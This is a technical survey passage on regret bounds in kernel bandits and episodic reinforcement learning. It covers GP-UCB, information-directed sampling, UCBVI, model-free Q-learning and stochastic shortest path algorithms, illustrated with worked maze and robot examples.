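Srinivas and colleagues measure how hard f is to learn by its maximum information gain γ_T, the largest reduction in uncertainty about f that any T observations can give. For a Gaussian process, the information gain from a set of observations is ½ ln det(I + K/λ). With the linear kernel, this determinant equals det V / det λI, so the information gain is half the quantity that limited the widths in the linear proof. For ten features and a million rounds, γ_T is at most 58.

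With a million unrelated options, by contrast, trying each once yields ½ ln 2 of information per try when λ = 1, or about 347,000 in total. The gain per try doesn't shrink until every option has been tried. A small γ_T means that observations soon become redundant because the options have a lot in common.

If f is a draw from the assumed Gaussian process and there are finitely many options, K in total, GP-UCB has regret of order √(Tγ_T ln K), up to further logarithms, so the number of options enters only through its logarithm. The information gain of a set does not depend on the observed rewards, so a computer can bound γ_T before the first round. Greedily adding the most uncertain option each time achieves at least 63% of the maximum information gain, because each new observation adds less than it would have added to a smaller set.

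In a test to find the hottest spot in an office building with 46 temperature sensors, GP-UCB did as well as expected improvement, an established rule without a regret bound. Both clearly beat the other methods tried. On simulated functions, GP-UCB did better after Srinivas and colleagues divided β² by five, so the theoretical margin was wider than necessary.

### The Chowdhury–Gopalan bound

The assumption that f is a random draw from a known distribution is hard to check. We can instead let f be any fixed function whose norm under the kernel is at most a known number B. This norm measures how abruptly f changes relative to the kernel, and for the linear kernel it is the length of θ. With a squared exponential kernel, the two assumptions do not overlap, because a random draw from the Gaussian process is almost surely too rough to have a finite norm.

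Srinivas and colleagues proved a bound for this case as well, but with a multiplier that contains 300γ ln³(t/δ) under a square root. For ten linear features, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is about 9,000. The margin of an option would still be about 9 after a million tries, so with rewards of at most 1 the algorithm would do nothing but explore. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, reduced the multiplier to

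β_t = B + R√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

which is about 12 with the same settings and B = R = 1.

Their theorem assumes that the norm of f is at most B, that k(x, x) is at most 1 for every option, and that the noise, given the past, has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The set of options may be infinite. With λ = 1 + 2/T, the regret over T rounds satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

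Regret(T) = O(B√(Tγ_T) + √(Tγ_T(γ_T + ln(1/δ)))).

The proof has the same structure as the one for linear features:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate μ_{t−1}(x) is within β_t·σ_{t−1}(x) of f(x) for all options and all rounds at once.
- Whenever this holds, the regret in round t is at most 2β_t·σ_{t−1}(x_t), where x_t is the chosen option.
- The uncertainties σ_{t−1}(x_t) add up to at most √(4(T + 2)γ_T).

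Multiplying the last two gives the bound with its constant, Regret(T) ≤ 4β_T√((T + 2)γ_T). In the ten-feature example, the bound is about 367,000. Diaz-Bone and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove their bound for DISCOVER.

For large γ_T the regret bound is of order γ_T√T, so the average regret falls to ε after about γ_T²/ε² rounds. With the linear kernel, γ_T grows like d ln T, so the bound is again d√T up to a logarithmic factor.

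Chowdhury and Gopalan also ran their algorithm for 30,000 rounds on random functions of one variable, where it had the lowest regret of the five methods tested. Expected improvement and a related rule did better on two standard test functions, where none of the methods had the right kernel. They suspect that UCB rules depend more on having the right kernel. All the guarantees above assume that the agent has it.

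### How the curse of dimensionality returns

Whether γ_T stays small depends on the kernel and on the input dimension m, the number of coordinates that describe an option. For example, the setting of a six-joint robot arm has m = 6. For the linear kernel, the coordinates are the features, so m = d and γ_T grows only in proportion to m. Other kernels allow many more functions, and γ_T can grow much faster.

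Suppose each joint angle ranges from 0 to 1 and the reward function has a length scale of 0.2. An observation then gives little information about the reward at points more than a few tenths away. There are about 5 separate regions to check with one joint, 5⁶ = 15,625 with six, and nearly ten million with ten. Smoothness lets one observation give information about nearby options, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with m.

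For the squared exponential kernel with m coordinates, Srinivas and colleagues bounded γ_T by a constant times (ln T)^(m+1). At a million rounds, (ln T)^(m+1) is 191 for one coordinate and about 96 million for six. A million unrelated options would give a γ_T of only 347,000, so the bound is no help for six coordinates.

Matérn kernels allow rougher functions, with a parameter ν that is higher for smoother functions. For these kernels γ_T can grow like a power of T. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives the improved bound on γ_T as T^(m/(2ν+m)), apart from logarithms, where m is the number of coordinates. With ν = 2.5 and six coordinates this is T^0.55, so the Chowdhury–Gopalan regret bound, of order γ_T√T, grows like T^1.05, which is faster than T and therefore guarantees nothing.

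Other algorithms have regret of order √(Tγ_T). For Matérn kernels, *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) gives this as T^((ν+m)/(2ν+m)), which grows more slowly than T for every ν and m and is T^0.77 in the example. The average regret then falls to ε after about (1/ε)^(2+m/ν) rounds. Ignoring constants, for ε = 0.1 and ν = 2.5 that is about 25,000 rounds with six coordinates and ten billion with twenty.

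### Newer regret bounds for GP-UCB

The extra factor of √γ_T in γ_T√T, compared with √(Tγ_T), comes from the margin. GP-UCB chooses each option based on earlier rewards, including their noise, and the term of order √γ_T in its multiplier accounts for this dependence. SupKernelUCB (Valko and colleagues, 2013) collects its data in stages so that it can use the narrower margins that are valid when noise does not influence the choices. *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (2026) proves that no algorithm can improve on √(Tγ_T) in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors, and extends the matching upper bound to continuous sets of options under a smoothness condition.

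Hu and Simchi-Levi proved that for some kernels, no analysis can remove √γ_T from GP-UCB's margin. They add a linear kernel to a periodic one and construct a sequence of choices after which, with probability at least 6/11, the estimate for one fixed option is wrong by a multiple of √γ_T times its uncertainty. GP-UCB would not necessarily make those choices, so its regret may still be lower than γ_T√T. Whether √γ_T can be removed for squared exponential and Matérn kernels remains open. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) improves the guarantee by increasing the penalty λ with the number of rounds, and proves that GP-UCB's regret then grows more slowly than T for the Matérn family.

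Stronger assumptions give much lower regret. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves that if f is drawn from a known Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel, GP-UCB's regret is of order √T·ln T, so the input dimension affects only the constant. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (2025) proves that if f is a fixed function and the rewards have no noise, the total regret under the same kernel stays below a constant however long the algorithm runs.

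### Options that are poor but informative

An optimistic rule tries an option only while that option might be the best. When options share features, a clearly bad option can provide the most information about the good ones for the regret it incurs. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) proved in *The End of Optimism?* that ignoring such options can make long-run regret arbitrarily many times larger than necessary.

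The counterexample has two features and three options. Suppose the true weights are θ = (1, 0), so the option (1, 0) has an average reward of 1, (0.99, 0.02) has 0.99, and (0, 1) has 0. The agent doesn't know θ, and it has to rule out a second weight above 0.5, which would make (0.99, 0.02) better than (1, 0). With noise of standard deviation 1, this takes about 8 ln T tries of (0, 1), each of which loses 1, for a total loss of about 8 ln T. Trying (0.99, 0.02) instead reveals so little about the second weight that the agent would need about 20,000 ln T tries. Each loses only 0.01, but the total loss is about 200 ln T.

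With a margin of √(2 ln T) times the width, an optimistic rule stops trying (0, 1) after about 2 ln T tries, because that option's score has fallen below 1. The rule must get the remaining information from (0.99, 0.02), so its regret is about 150 ln T. Over a million rounds, that is a regret of about 2,100, when 110 is achievable. The ratio between the two grows without limit as the second-best option gets closer to the best. A wider margin would fix this example, but for any margin that grows like √(ln T), Lattimore and Szepesvári can construct another example in which optimism fails.

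The worst-case bound of order d√T still holds, so the objection is that UCB does worse than necessary on particular problems. Lattimore and Szepesvári also give an algorithm that attains the lowest possible long-run regret. It estimates the rewards roughly, calculates how often to try each option, and falls back on UCB if the estimates are wrong. They consider the algorithm naive, and their proof applies only as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

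Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, had already proposed a rule that puts a value on information directly. It starts from a prior probability distribution over the possible reward functions. In each round it chooses among the options, possibly at random, so as to minimize

(expected regret in this round)² / (expected information about which option is best).

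Information-directed sampling can therefore choose a poor option if it is informative enough. Suppose one of K options gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, while an extra option gives 1/(2i), where i is the number of the option that gives 1. The extra option never gives more than 0.5, so an optimistic rule ignores it and tries the others one by one. Information-directed sampling tries the extra option once, and its reward identifies the best option.

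The number of features d can also overstate the difficulty. Suppose the agent knows that exactly one of 1,024 features matters, and an option can spread its weight evenly over any group of features. UCB tests the features one at a time and may need about a thousand rounds. Information-directed sampling needs ten, because each round halves the set of features that could be the one that matters.

The rule requires a prior, and calculating the information can be slow when there are many options. For linear bandits, Kirschner and colleagues developed a version in 2021 that attains the lowest possible long-run regret. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) reports simulations of the three-option problem in which one of its new rules performed about as well as that version and much better than linear UCB.

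## UCBVI: optimism in tasks made of many steps

A maze has far too many policies for UCB1 to treat each one as an option. Scoring each action in each state gives a much shorter list, with 4,000 entries for 1,000 states and 4 actions, but a robot cannot choose freely from it, because it has to reach a state before it can try an action there.

### Why random exploration fails

The combination lock, in which one wrong action spoils the whole episode, shows how much this can slow learning. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) analyses it for Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the total reward that follows each action in each state. In the paper's version, the agent must pick the one right action in each of the first H/2 steps to collect a reward of 1 in each of the remaining H/2. All estimates start at zero, and the agent picks the action with the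 highest estimate, apart from an occasional random move. Until it gets the whole sequence right, every episode returns zero and no estimate changes, so it keeps choosing at random. With 4 actions and 50 steps, it needs about 10¹⁵ episodes to succeed once.

An agent can open the lock by remembering the correct action at each stage, because that action always works. Learning is harder when the correct action can fail. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, describe River Swim, a chain of S states with the only reward at the right-hand end. The agent starts at the left-hand end and has S − 1 steps. An attempt to move right succeeds with probability 1 − 1/S, and otherwise the current carries the agent left. With 21 states, always swimming right reaches the reward in 38% of episodes, while choosing directions at random reaches it in about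 one episode in 2.8 million. Since swimming right sometimes fails, the agent can't rule out an action after one bad result and has to estimate probabilities from repeated tries.

### Count, estimate, add a bonus and plan

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, deal with both difficulties in an algorithm called upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI). They assume that the reward for each step is between 0 and 1 and that the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. The agent repeats the following for every episode:

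1. It counts how often it has taken each action a in each state s, which is n(s, a), and how often each next state s′ followed.
2. It estimates the transition probability p̂(s′ | s, a) as the fraction of those n(s, a) tries that led to s′.
3. It gives each action in each state a bonus, b(s, a) = 7HL/√n(s, a), where L = ln(5SAT/δ) and T is the total number of steps in all episodes.
4. It plans backwards from the last step. The value after step H is 0, and for h = H, H − 1, …, 1 it calculates Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a)·Vₕ₊₁(s′) + b(s, a), where the sum runs over all next states s′, and then Vₕ(s), the highest Qₕ(s, a) over the actions. It never lets Qₕ(s, a) exceed H or its value in the previous episode, and it sets Qₕ(s, a) to H for an action it has never tried.
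5. It runs the episode, taking the action with the highest Qₕ(s, a) at each step, and adds the transitions it observes to its records.

The backward calculation is value iteration, the standard way to solve a known MDP. UCBVI runs it on the estimated maze and treats the bonus as extra reward.

Planning with bonuses makes the robot travel to places it has not explored. Suppose H = 10, and the robot has found no reward in rooms 1 to 4 and has walked through them so often that its bonuses there have shrunk to 0.1. It has never opened the door in room 4, so opening it has a planned value of 10. The backward calculation passes this value to room 3, then to room 2 and room 1, so heading for the door is worth 10 even at the entrance. Wandering around the familiar rooms is worth at most 10 × 0.1 = 1. The robot therefore walks straight to room 4, although it has almost nothing to learn on the way.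 A rule that added a bonus only to the next move would give almost the same value to walking towards the door as to walking away from it.

The plan also takes risk into account. If each of the three moves to room 4 had a one-in-ten chance of sending the robot into a familiar dead end, the route would be worth between 7 and 8, which is still much more than 1. Once the robot has tried the door often enough without finding a reward, the bonus is small enough that the plan leads elsewhere. Later algorithms that learn to reach many goals reuse this combination of bonuses and backward planning.

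### The regret bound

The proof depends on the planned values being at least as high as the optimal ones. The robot doesn't know the optimal value function V⋆, but V⋆ is fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its average over n observed next states can be from its true mean. This error is of order H/√n, ignoring logarithms, and the bonus is large enough to cover it. So if the planned values at step h + 1 are at least as high as V⋆, those at step h are too. Both are 0 after the last step, so working backwards shows that the planned value at the entrance is at least the value of the best policy.

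The regret in an episode is therefore at most the planned value minus what the policy really earns on average. Apart from constants and smaller terms, this difference is the sum of the bonuses along the robot's route. If the robot tries an action in a state m times altogether, its bonuses there add up to about

H(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√m) ≤ 2H√m.

The total over all SA state-action pairs is largest when the robot spreads its T steps evenly among them, which gives 2H√(SAT). Since T = HN, the regret over N episodes is of order √(H³SAN).

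An earlier algorithm, UCRL2, bounded the total error in an action's S transition probabilities. This adds a factor of √S to the regret, and therefore a factor of S to the number of episodes. In a maze with 1,000 states, working directly with V⋆ needs 1,000 times fewer episodes.

Azar and colleagues then removed a factor of √H with a second bonus. The first one allows for the worst case at every step, where the value of the next state can be anywhere between 0 and H. But the total reward of an episode is also between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H², and the variances that arise at the individual steps add up to that variance. A typical step therefore has a variance of at most H, not H². The second bonus uses the observed variance of the next state's value, and with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most

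30HL√(SAN) + 2,500H²S²AL² + 4√(H³NL),

with L = ln(5HSAT/δ). For large N this is Õ(H√(SAN)). Some earlier work had suggested that no algorithm could do better than √(H³SAN).

Dividing by N gives an average shortfall of H√(SA/N), which falls to ε after about

N = H²SA/ε²

episodes. With 1,000 states, 4 actions, H = 50 and ε = 5, which is a tenth of the largest possible reward, this is 2,500 × 4,000 / 25 = 400,000 episodes. They contain 20 million steps, or 5,000 tries of each action in each state on average.

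The figure of 400,000 comes from the leading term alone. The second term, H²S²A, doesn't grow with N, but in this maze it is 10 billion even without its constant and logarithms. Its average per episode falls to 5 only after 2 billion episodes, and the leading term exceeds it only after about 10 trillion.

The constants in the bonus also matter. With δ = 0.05, the simple bonus 7HL/√n stays above H, the highest possible value, until the robot has tried an action in a state about 43,000 times, so most actions would still count as completely unknown after 400,000 episodes. Belomestny and colleagues give a narrower bonus, 2H√(ln(SAHN/δ)/n), which falls below H after 113 tries, for a version that keeps separate counts for each step of the episode. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, tightened the variance-based bonus and the constants in the proof, which clearly improved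 the algorithm's performance in their experiments.

Random noise can replace the bonus. Randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) adds noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise for actions the agent has tried less often, and plans as if the noisy rewards were the true ones. Independent noise at different steps partly cancels along a route, so the noise has to be large, and the regret bound has higher powers of both S and H. A later version, which attains the best possible worst-case rate, draws a single random number per episode and uses it for all actions, so the plan is either optimistic at every step or pessimistic at every step. According to Belomestny and colleagues, randomized methods often do better than bonuses in practice.

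### Why the factor SA stays

A general MDP can contain a bandit problem with unrelated options. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, use a tree in which each action leads to a different branch. At the leaves, all actions but one lead to a good state or a bad state with probability 1/2 each, and the agent stays in that state until the episode ends. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0. The remaining action, at a single leaf, leads to the good state with a slightly higher probability, 1/2 + ε′.

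Finding that action increases the total reward by about ε′H. With H = 50, a shortfall of ε = 5 corresponds to ε′ = 0.1, and telling a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.5 takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 tries. Most states of the tree are leaves, so there are about SA = 4,000 candidate pairs of leaf and action. Trying an action at one leaf gives no information about the other leaves, so testing all the candidates takes on the order of 400,000 episodes. In general, (H/ε)² tries for each of SA candidates gives H²SA/ε², which is UCBVI's leading term.

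A task can take many episodes to learn even when the reward is only a few moves away. With four actions, a tree of 1,365 states has 1,024 leaves, each five moves from the root, and the agent doesn't know which leaf is best. A bound that grows with the distance but not with the number of states therefore needs an assumption that rules out trees like this, such as transitions that are linear in a few features.

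The lower bound is higher if transition probabilities may depend on the step, as in a building where some doors open only at certain times. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues add a waiting room where the agent can stay before entering the tree, and let the special action work only at one particular step. The agent has to find the right step as well as the right leaf and action, so there are about HSA candidates and the lower bound is of order H³SA/ε² episodes, or 20 million in the example. The same factor of H appears when such a problem is turned into an ordinary MDP by copying every state for each step, which replaces S by HS.

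### Learning without a model

In a problem with step-dependent transitions, UCBVI has to store an estimate for every combination of state, action, next state and step, which is S²AH = 200 million numbers in the example. Q-learning stores only the SAH = 200,000 values Qₕ(s, a) and some counts. Methods like this are called model-free because they never estimate the transition probabilities.

Jin and colleagues proved that Q-learning explores efficiently if it uses a bonus instead of random moves. All values start at H. When the agent takes action a in state s at step h for the t-th time, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it updates

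Qₕ(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Qₕ(s, a) + α·(r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) + b),

with α = (H + 1)/(H + t) and a bonus b proportional to √(H³/t), apart from a logarithm. It then always takes the action with the highest value.

The learning rate α is higher than the 1/t of an ordinary average. The early updates used values for the next step that were still far too high, and an ordinary average would give them as much weight as later ones. Earlier results for such averages needed a number of tries exponential in H. With the higher rate, only about the most recent 1/H of the tries have much weight, or the last 2% when H = 50. Using so few tries makes the estimate noisier, so the bonus has to be √H times larger than UCBVI's simple bonus.

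The resulting bound is of order H⁵SA/ε² episodes, or 50 billion in the example, compared with the lower bound of 20 million. A variance-based bonus improves the leading term to H⁴SA/ε², or one billion episodes. But this version's regret bound has another term, √(H⁹S³A³), which alone requires about two trillion episodes, so the simple version has the better guarantee for this maze.

### Removing the initial sample requirement

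UCBVI's bound matches the lower bound only after a very large number of episodes, which researchers call the burn-in cost. The bound's second term arises because the estimated model has far more entries than the value function. With 1,000 possible next states, 5,000 tries of an action are too few to estimate each transition probability accurately. The proof also has to account for the planned values and the estimated probabilities depending on the same data.

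Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, eliminated the burn-in cost for step-dependent transitions. They modified an algorithm called Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP), which also plans with bonuses but updates its estimate for an action only when the number of tries has doubled. The proof then has to cover only the limited number of ways in which the counts can double. Their bound is Õ(H³SA/ε²) episodes for every ε, which matches the lower bound. Earlier algorithms needed additional episodes:

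| Algorithm | Additional episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | S²AH³/ε | 100 billion |
| MVP, original version | S²AH²/ε | 2 billion |
| UCB-Advantage (model-free) | S^(8/3)·A²·H¹¹/ε^(4/3) | about 10²⁷ |
| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage (model-free) | SAH⁶/ε | 12.5 trillion |
| MVP, modified version | none | none |

A maze whose transitions never change is a special case, so the bound of 20 million episodes applies to it too. This is lower than the two billion from UCBVI's bound for such mazes, but still 50 times the lower bound of 400,000. Soft-O notation omits logarithmic factors, and the regret bound contains the fifth power of a logarithm under the square root. Including it would multiply the number of episodes in the example by more than 30 million.

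The same algorithm has a bound that depends on the length of the best route. If the robot receives a penalty of 1 for every step it spends away from its goal, and the best policy's average total penalty is c⋆, the regret is Õ(√(SAH²c⋆N) + SAH²). For a goal 12 steps away, the two terms require 4.8 million and 2 million episodes, compared with 20 million from the general bound. A closer goal reduces the first term because c⋆ replaces one factor of H, but both terms still grow with the number of states and actions. Zhang and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds.

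Model-free methods have not yet matched model-based ones. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced Q-EarlySettled-Advantage, whose burn-in grows only linearly with S, compared with S⁶ for the previous best memory-efficient method. Its burn-in still grows with a high power of H. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a model-free method can be optimal at every sample size and still use little memory.

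### Treating whole policies as options

Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms*, do run bandit algorithms with policies as the arms, for MDPs in which only one sequence of states and actions leads to each state. Card games against an opponent with a fixed strategy have this structure when the player's state is everything the player has seen and done so far.

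The value of a policy π in a tree is

V(π) = sum of q(σ)·ρ(σ) over the endings σ that π can reach.

Here ρ(σ) is the reward at ending σ, known to the player, and q(σ) is the probability that the cards and the opponent lead there if the player makes the necessary moves. Every game in which the player follows a policy with those moves provides data on q(σ), even if the game ends elsewhere. In a poker game with a jack, a queen and a king, two policies that differ only in how they play the king share all their data on the other two cards.

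The estimate of q(σ) is the number of games that ended in σ divided by the number of games in which the policy allowed it. A policy's score is its estimated value plus a margin of √(8 ln(1/δ)/(3m)), where m is the number of tries of its least-tried ending. Because each game has only one ending, the estimates for different endings are not independent, but their errors tend to offset each other. Shah and colleagues prove that the margin remains valid.

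UCB-T plays the policy with the highest score in each episode. LUCB-T is the corresponding version of LUCB, for finding a near-best policy when losses don't count. Neither has to list the policies, because working up the tree from the endings finds the highest score in time polynomial in the number of states. LUCB-T's bound on the number of episodes sums a term for each ending rather than each policy. It depends on the number of policies, A^S, only through the logarithm, S ln A.

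The bound also contains a factor equal to the number of endings. A variant removes this factor by discarding data until every ending of a policy has the same number of tries. In five-card Kuhn poker, which has 1,024 policies, the variant needed 4.9 million episodes with ε = δ = 0.05, compared with 3.6 million for LUCB-T and 7.9 million for ordinary LUCB, which keeps a separate average for each policy. In the three-card game, which has only 64 policies, ordinary LUCB was the fastest, with 0.47 million episodes against LUCB-T's 2.2 million.

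On a blind version of tic-tac-toe with 10 to 20 million states, UCB-T had lower regret than three algorithms from the literature on games. One of them, UCT, did better on smaller problems. Shah and colleagues found no working implementation of MVP to include in the comparison.

The method relies on known rewards. If the player also had to learn ρ(σ), only games that ended in σ would help, and rare endings would take very long to learn. The method also relies on the tree having few endings. In an ordinary maze, different routes lead to the same room, and a tree needs a separate copy of the room for every route. Fifty steps with four actions give about 10³⁰ routes, even if no move fails, while UCBVI needs counts for only 4,000 state-action pairs.

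## Stochastic shortest path: reaching one fixed goal

UCBVI and the other MDP algorithms assume that every episode ends after H steps. That cut-off is artificial for a robot that has to reach a charging station, because the attempt is over when the robot arrives. In the stochastic shortest path (SSP) problem, an episode ends only when the agent reaches a given goal state. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to minimize the total cost. If every step costs 1, this means reaching the goal as quickly as possible.

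A policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and the theory assumes that at least one such policy exists. Three quantities describe how far away the goal is, each taken from the state where it is largest:

- B is the expected cost of the best proper policy.
- T⋆ is the expected number of steps that this policy takes.
- D, the diameter, is the expected number of steps of the fastest policy, whatever it costs.

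If c_min is the lowest cost of any step, then B ≤ D ≤ T⋆ ≤ B/c_min. The gaps can be large. Suppose a robot can drive to the goal in 10 steps that cost 1 each, or creep there in 500 steps that cost 0.01 each. Creeping has the lower total cost, so B = 5 and T⋆ = 500, while D = 10 because driving takes fewer steps.

In a maze where every step costs 1 and moves never fail, B, D and T⋆ all equal the distance from the farthest state to the goal. For example, if a maze has 1,000 states and 4 actions, and its goal is 12 steps from the entrance and 50 steps from the farthest corner, then B = D = T⋆ = 50.

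### Policies that never finish

With a horizon of H steps, even the worst policy loses at most H per episode. Without one, a robot that wrongly expects a locked door to open may push against it forever, and a single episode then has infinite cost. The agent therefore can't do what UCBVI does, which is to choose a policy at the start of an episode and follow it to the end. It must be able to change its mind on the way, and the definition of regret has to allow for this:

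Regret(N) = total cost paid in N episodes − N × (expected cost of the best proper policy from the entrance).

Imposing a horizon H can make the robot learn to wait instead of going to the goal. If waiting costs 0.1 per step and going to the goal costs 12, then over 50 steps the robot does better by waiting, which costs only 5. Going to the goal costs less than waiting only if H is above 120. The robot doesn't know this number in advance, and choosing a large H to be safe makes UCBVI's bound larger.

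Minimizing the average cost per step fails in a similar way. Suppose standing still costs 0.1, walking through the exit costs 1, and a free step then returns the robot to the start. Leaving costs 0.5 per step on average, so the robot would stand still forever.

Planning is also harder. With no last step to calculate backwards from, the agent has to repeat the calculation until the values settle. Before the robot first finds the goal, no policy reaches it in the estimated maze, so the values grow without limit.

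### How UC-SSP forces episodes to end

Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2019), in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first algorithm for general SSP problems whose average regret shrinks to zero. Their algorithm, UC-SSP, gives every policy a time limit. In episode k it does the following:

1. It considers all the mazes that are consistent with its data and finds the policy with the lowest expected cost in the most favourable one.
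2. It calculates how many steps this policy would need in the favourable maze for the probability of not having arrived to fall to 1/√k, whatever the starting state. This number is the time limit.
3. It follows the policy until the robot arrives or the time runs out.
4. If the time runs out, it stops trying to save costs. It treats every step as costing 1, finds the policy that would be fastest in the most favourable maze, and starts from where the robot is, with a new time limit. It repeats this until the robot arrives.

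If the favourable maze were the real one, the expected number of episodes in which the robot failed to reach the goal within its first limit would be at most 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N. This sum is below 2√N, or 200 for 10,000 episodes. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities cause additional failures, whose number also grows like √N because every failure adds data. When all steps have the same cost, the first limit is at most about 6D ln(2√N), or 1,600 steps in the example maze after 10,000 episodes.

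The resulting regret is of order DS√(DAN/c_min), plus a term that does not grow with N. If some steps have zero cost, this bound is infinite. A variant that adds a small artificial cost to every step has regret of order N^(2/3).

### Closing the gap to the lower bound

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the time limits with a simpler rule. Its algorithm, which later papers call Bernstein-SSP, lowers the estimated probability of each next state other than the goal to the smallest plausible value and adds the difference to the probability of moving to the goal. In the resulting model, every action has some chance of leading straight to the goal, so every policy is proper. The algorithm replans whenever the number of times it has tried some action doubles, even in the middle of an episode.

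The proof that all episodes end is indirect. Apart from logarithms and smaller terms, the total cost C paid so far satisfies

C ≤ NB + m√C, with m of order S√(AB).

Because √C grows more slowly than C, C can't exceed (m + √(NB))² = NB + 2m√(NB) + m². The total cost is therefore finite, and so is the number of steps, because each step costs at least c_min. The middle term, 2m√(NB), gives regret of order BS√(AN). The proof never shows that any particular policy is proper.

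Cohen and colleagues also proved that for every learner there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least B√(SAN)/1024, even if every step costs 1. Their upper bound was higher by a factor of √S, and two algorithms closed this gap in 2021. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path*, turned the problem into one with a fixed horizon. Their algorithm, ULCVI, uses a horizon proportional to T⋆ and adds a final cost proportional to B if the robot has not reached the goal by then, so the robot no longer benefits from waiting. ULCVI has to know both T⋆ and B.

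EB-SSP, from Tarbouriech, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Shortest Path*, needs neither. Like UCBVI, it plans with one bonus per action, which it subtracts from the cost. It also shifts its estimates slightly towards the goal. After n tries of an action, it multiplies the estimated probabilities by n/(n + 1) and gives the remaining 1/(n + 1) to the goal. In the plan, an action tried nine times has at least a one-in-ten chance of leading straight to the goal, and an action tried 999 times has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. This shift makes the planned values converge, and it fades quickly enough to affect only a smaller term of the regret. Since the bonus depends on B, EB-SSP starts with a guess of 1 and raises it as episodes go by, when the total cost passes a threshold, or when the planned values exceed the guess.

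The table shows how many episodes each term of the bounds takes to fall to an average of 5 extra steps per episode in the example maze, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC-SSP | DS√(DAN/c_min) + S²AD² | 20 billion | 2 billion |
| Bernstein-SSP | BS√(AN) + √(B³S⁴A²/c_min) | 400 million | 280 million |
| ULCVI | B√(SAN) + T⋆⁴S²A | 400,000 | 5 trillion |
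| EB-SSP, B known | B√(SAN) + BS²A | 400,000 | 40 million |
| EB-SSP, B unknown | B√(SAN) + B³S³A | 400,000 | 100 trillion |
| Lower bound | B√(SAN) | 400,000 | none |

All the optimal algorithms have large second terms. For a robot that doesn't know B, the older Bernstein-SSP has the best guarantee in this maze, because it doesn't use B when every step has a positive cost.

Random sampling can replace the bonuses here too. In *OPSRL-SSP*, Xu, Wei and Chen (2026) draw several random sets of transition probabilities for each action and plan with the most favourable one. Their algorithm needs to know B, and it has the same bound as EB-SSP does when B is known. On 20 randomly generated problems, it had lower regret over 5,000 episodes than the versions of EB-SSP and ULCVI they tested, but Bernstein-SSP did about as well despite having a weaker bound.

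### Low regret without a good policy

With a fixed horizon, an algorithm with low regret yields a good final policy if we pick one of the policies it used at random. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) explains why this fails for SSP. The regret adds up the costs the robot actually incurred while its policy could change at any moment, so it doesn't bound the expected cost of any single policy. The algorithm may never have used a proper policy.

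Suppose a loose floorboard drops the robot into an unfamiliar cellar once in 10,000 episodes, and its current policy would walk in circles there. While the robot is still learning, this hardly affects the regret, because its counts for the cellar double quickly, it replans, and it finds the way out at a moderate cost. If someone freezes the policy before the robot has ever fallen in, the robot will eventually fall in and circle there forever, so the expected cost of the frozen policy is infinite.

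### Learning with a simulator

A simulator can try any action in any state, so the cellar is no longer hard to reach. The sample complexity is then the number of tries needed to find a policy whose expected cost is within ε of the best from every state. A low c_min makes this harder. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that a policy that is proper in the estimated maze is also proper in the real one if ηV ≤ 2c_min, where V is the policy's highest expected cost in the estimated maze and η is the largest total error in any action's estimated probabilities. With V = 50 and c_min = 1, an error of 0.04 is small enough. With c_min = 0.01, the condition requires an error of at most 0.0004, which takes about 10,000 times as many tries.

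More careful arguments reduce this penalty, but only to a factor of 1/c_min. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Reaching Goals is Hard*, proved that the number of tries needed in the worst case is of order

(B/c_min) × B²SA/ε²,

and gave an algorithm that matches it up to logarithms and smaller terms. With every step costing 1, B = 50 and ε = 5, this is 20 million tries, the same as the number of steps in UCBVI's 400,000 episodes of 50 steps. If the cheapest action costs 0.01, it is 2 billion.

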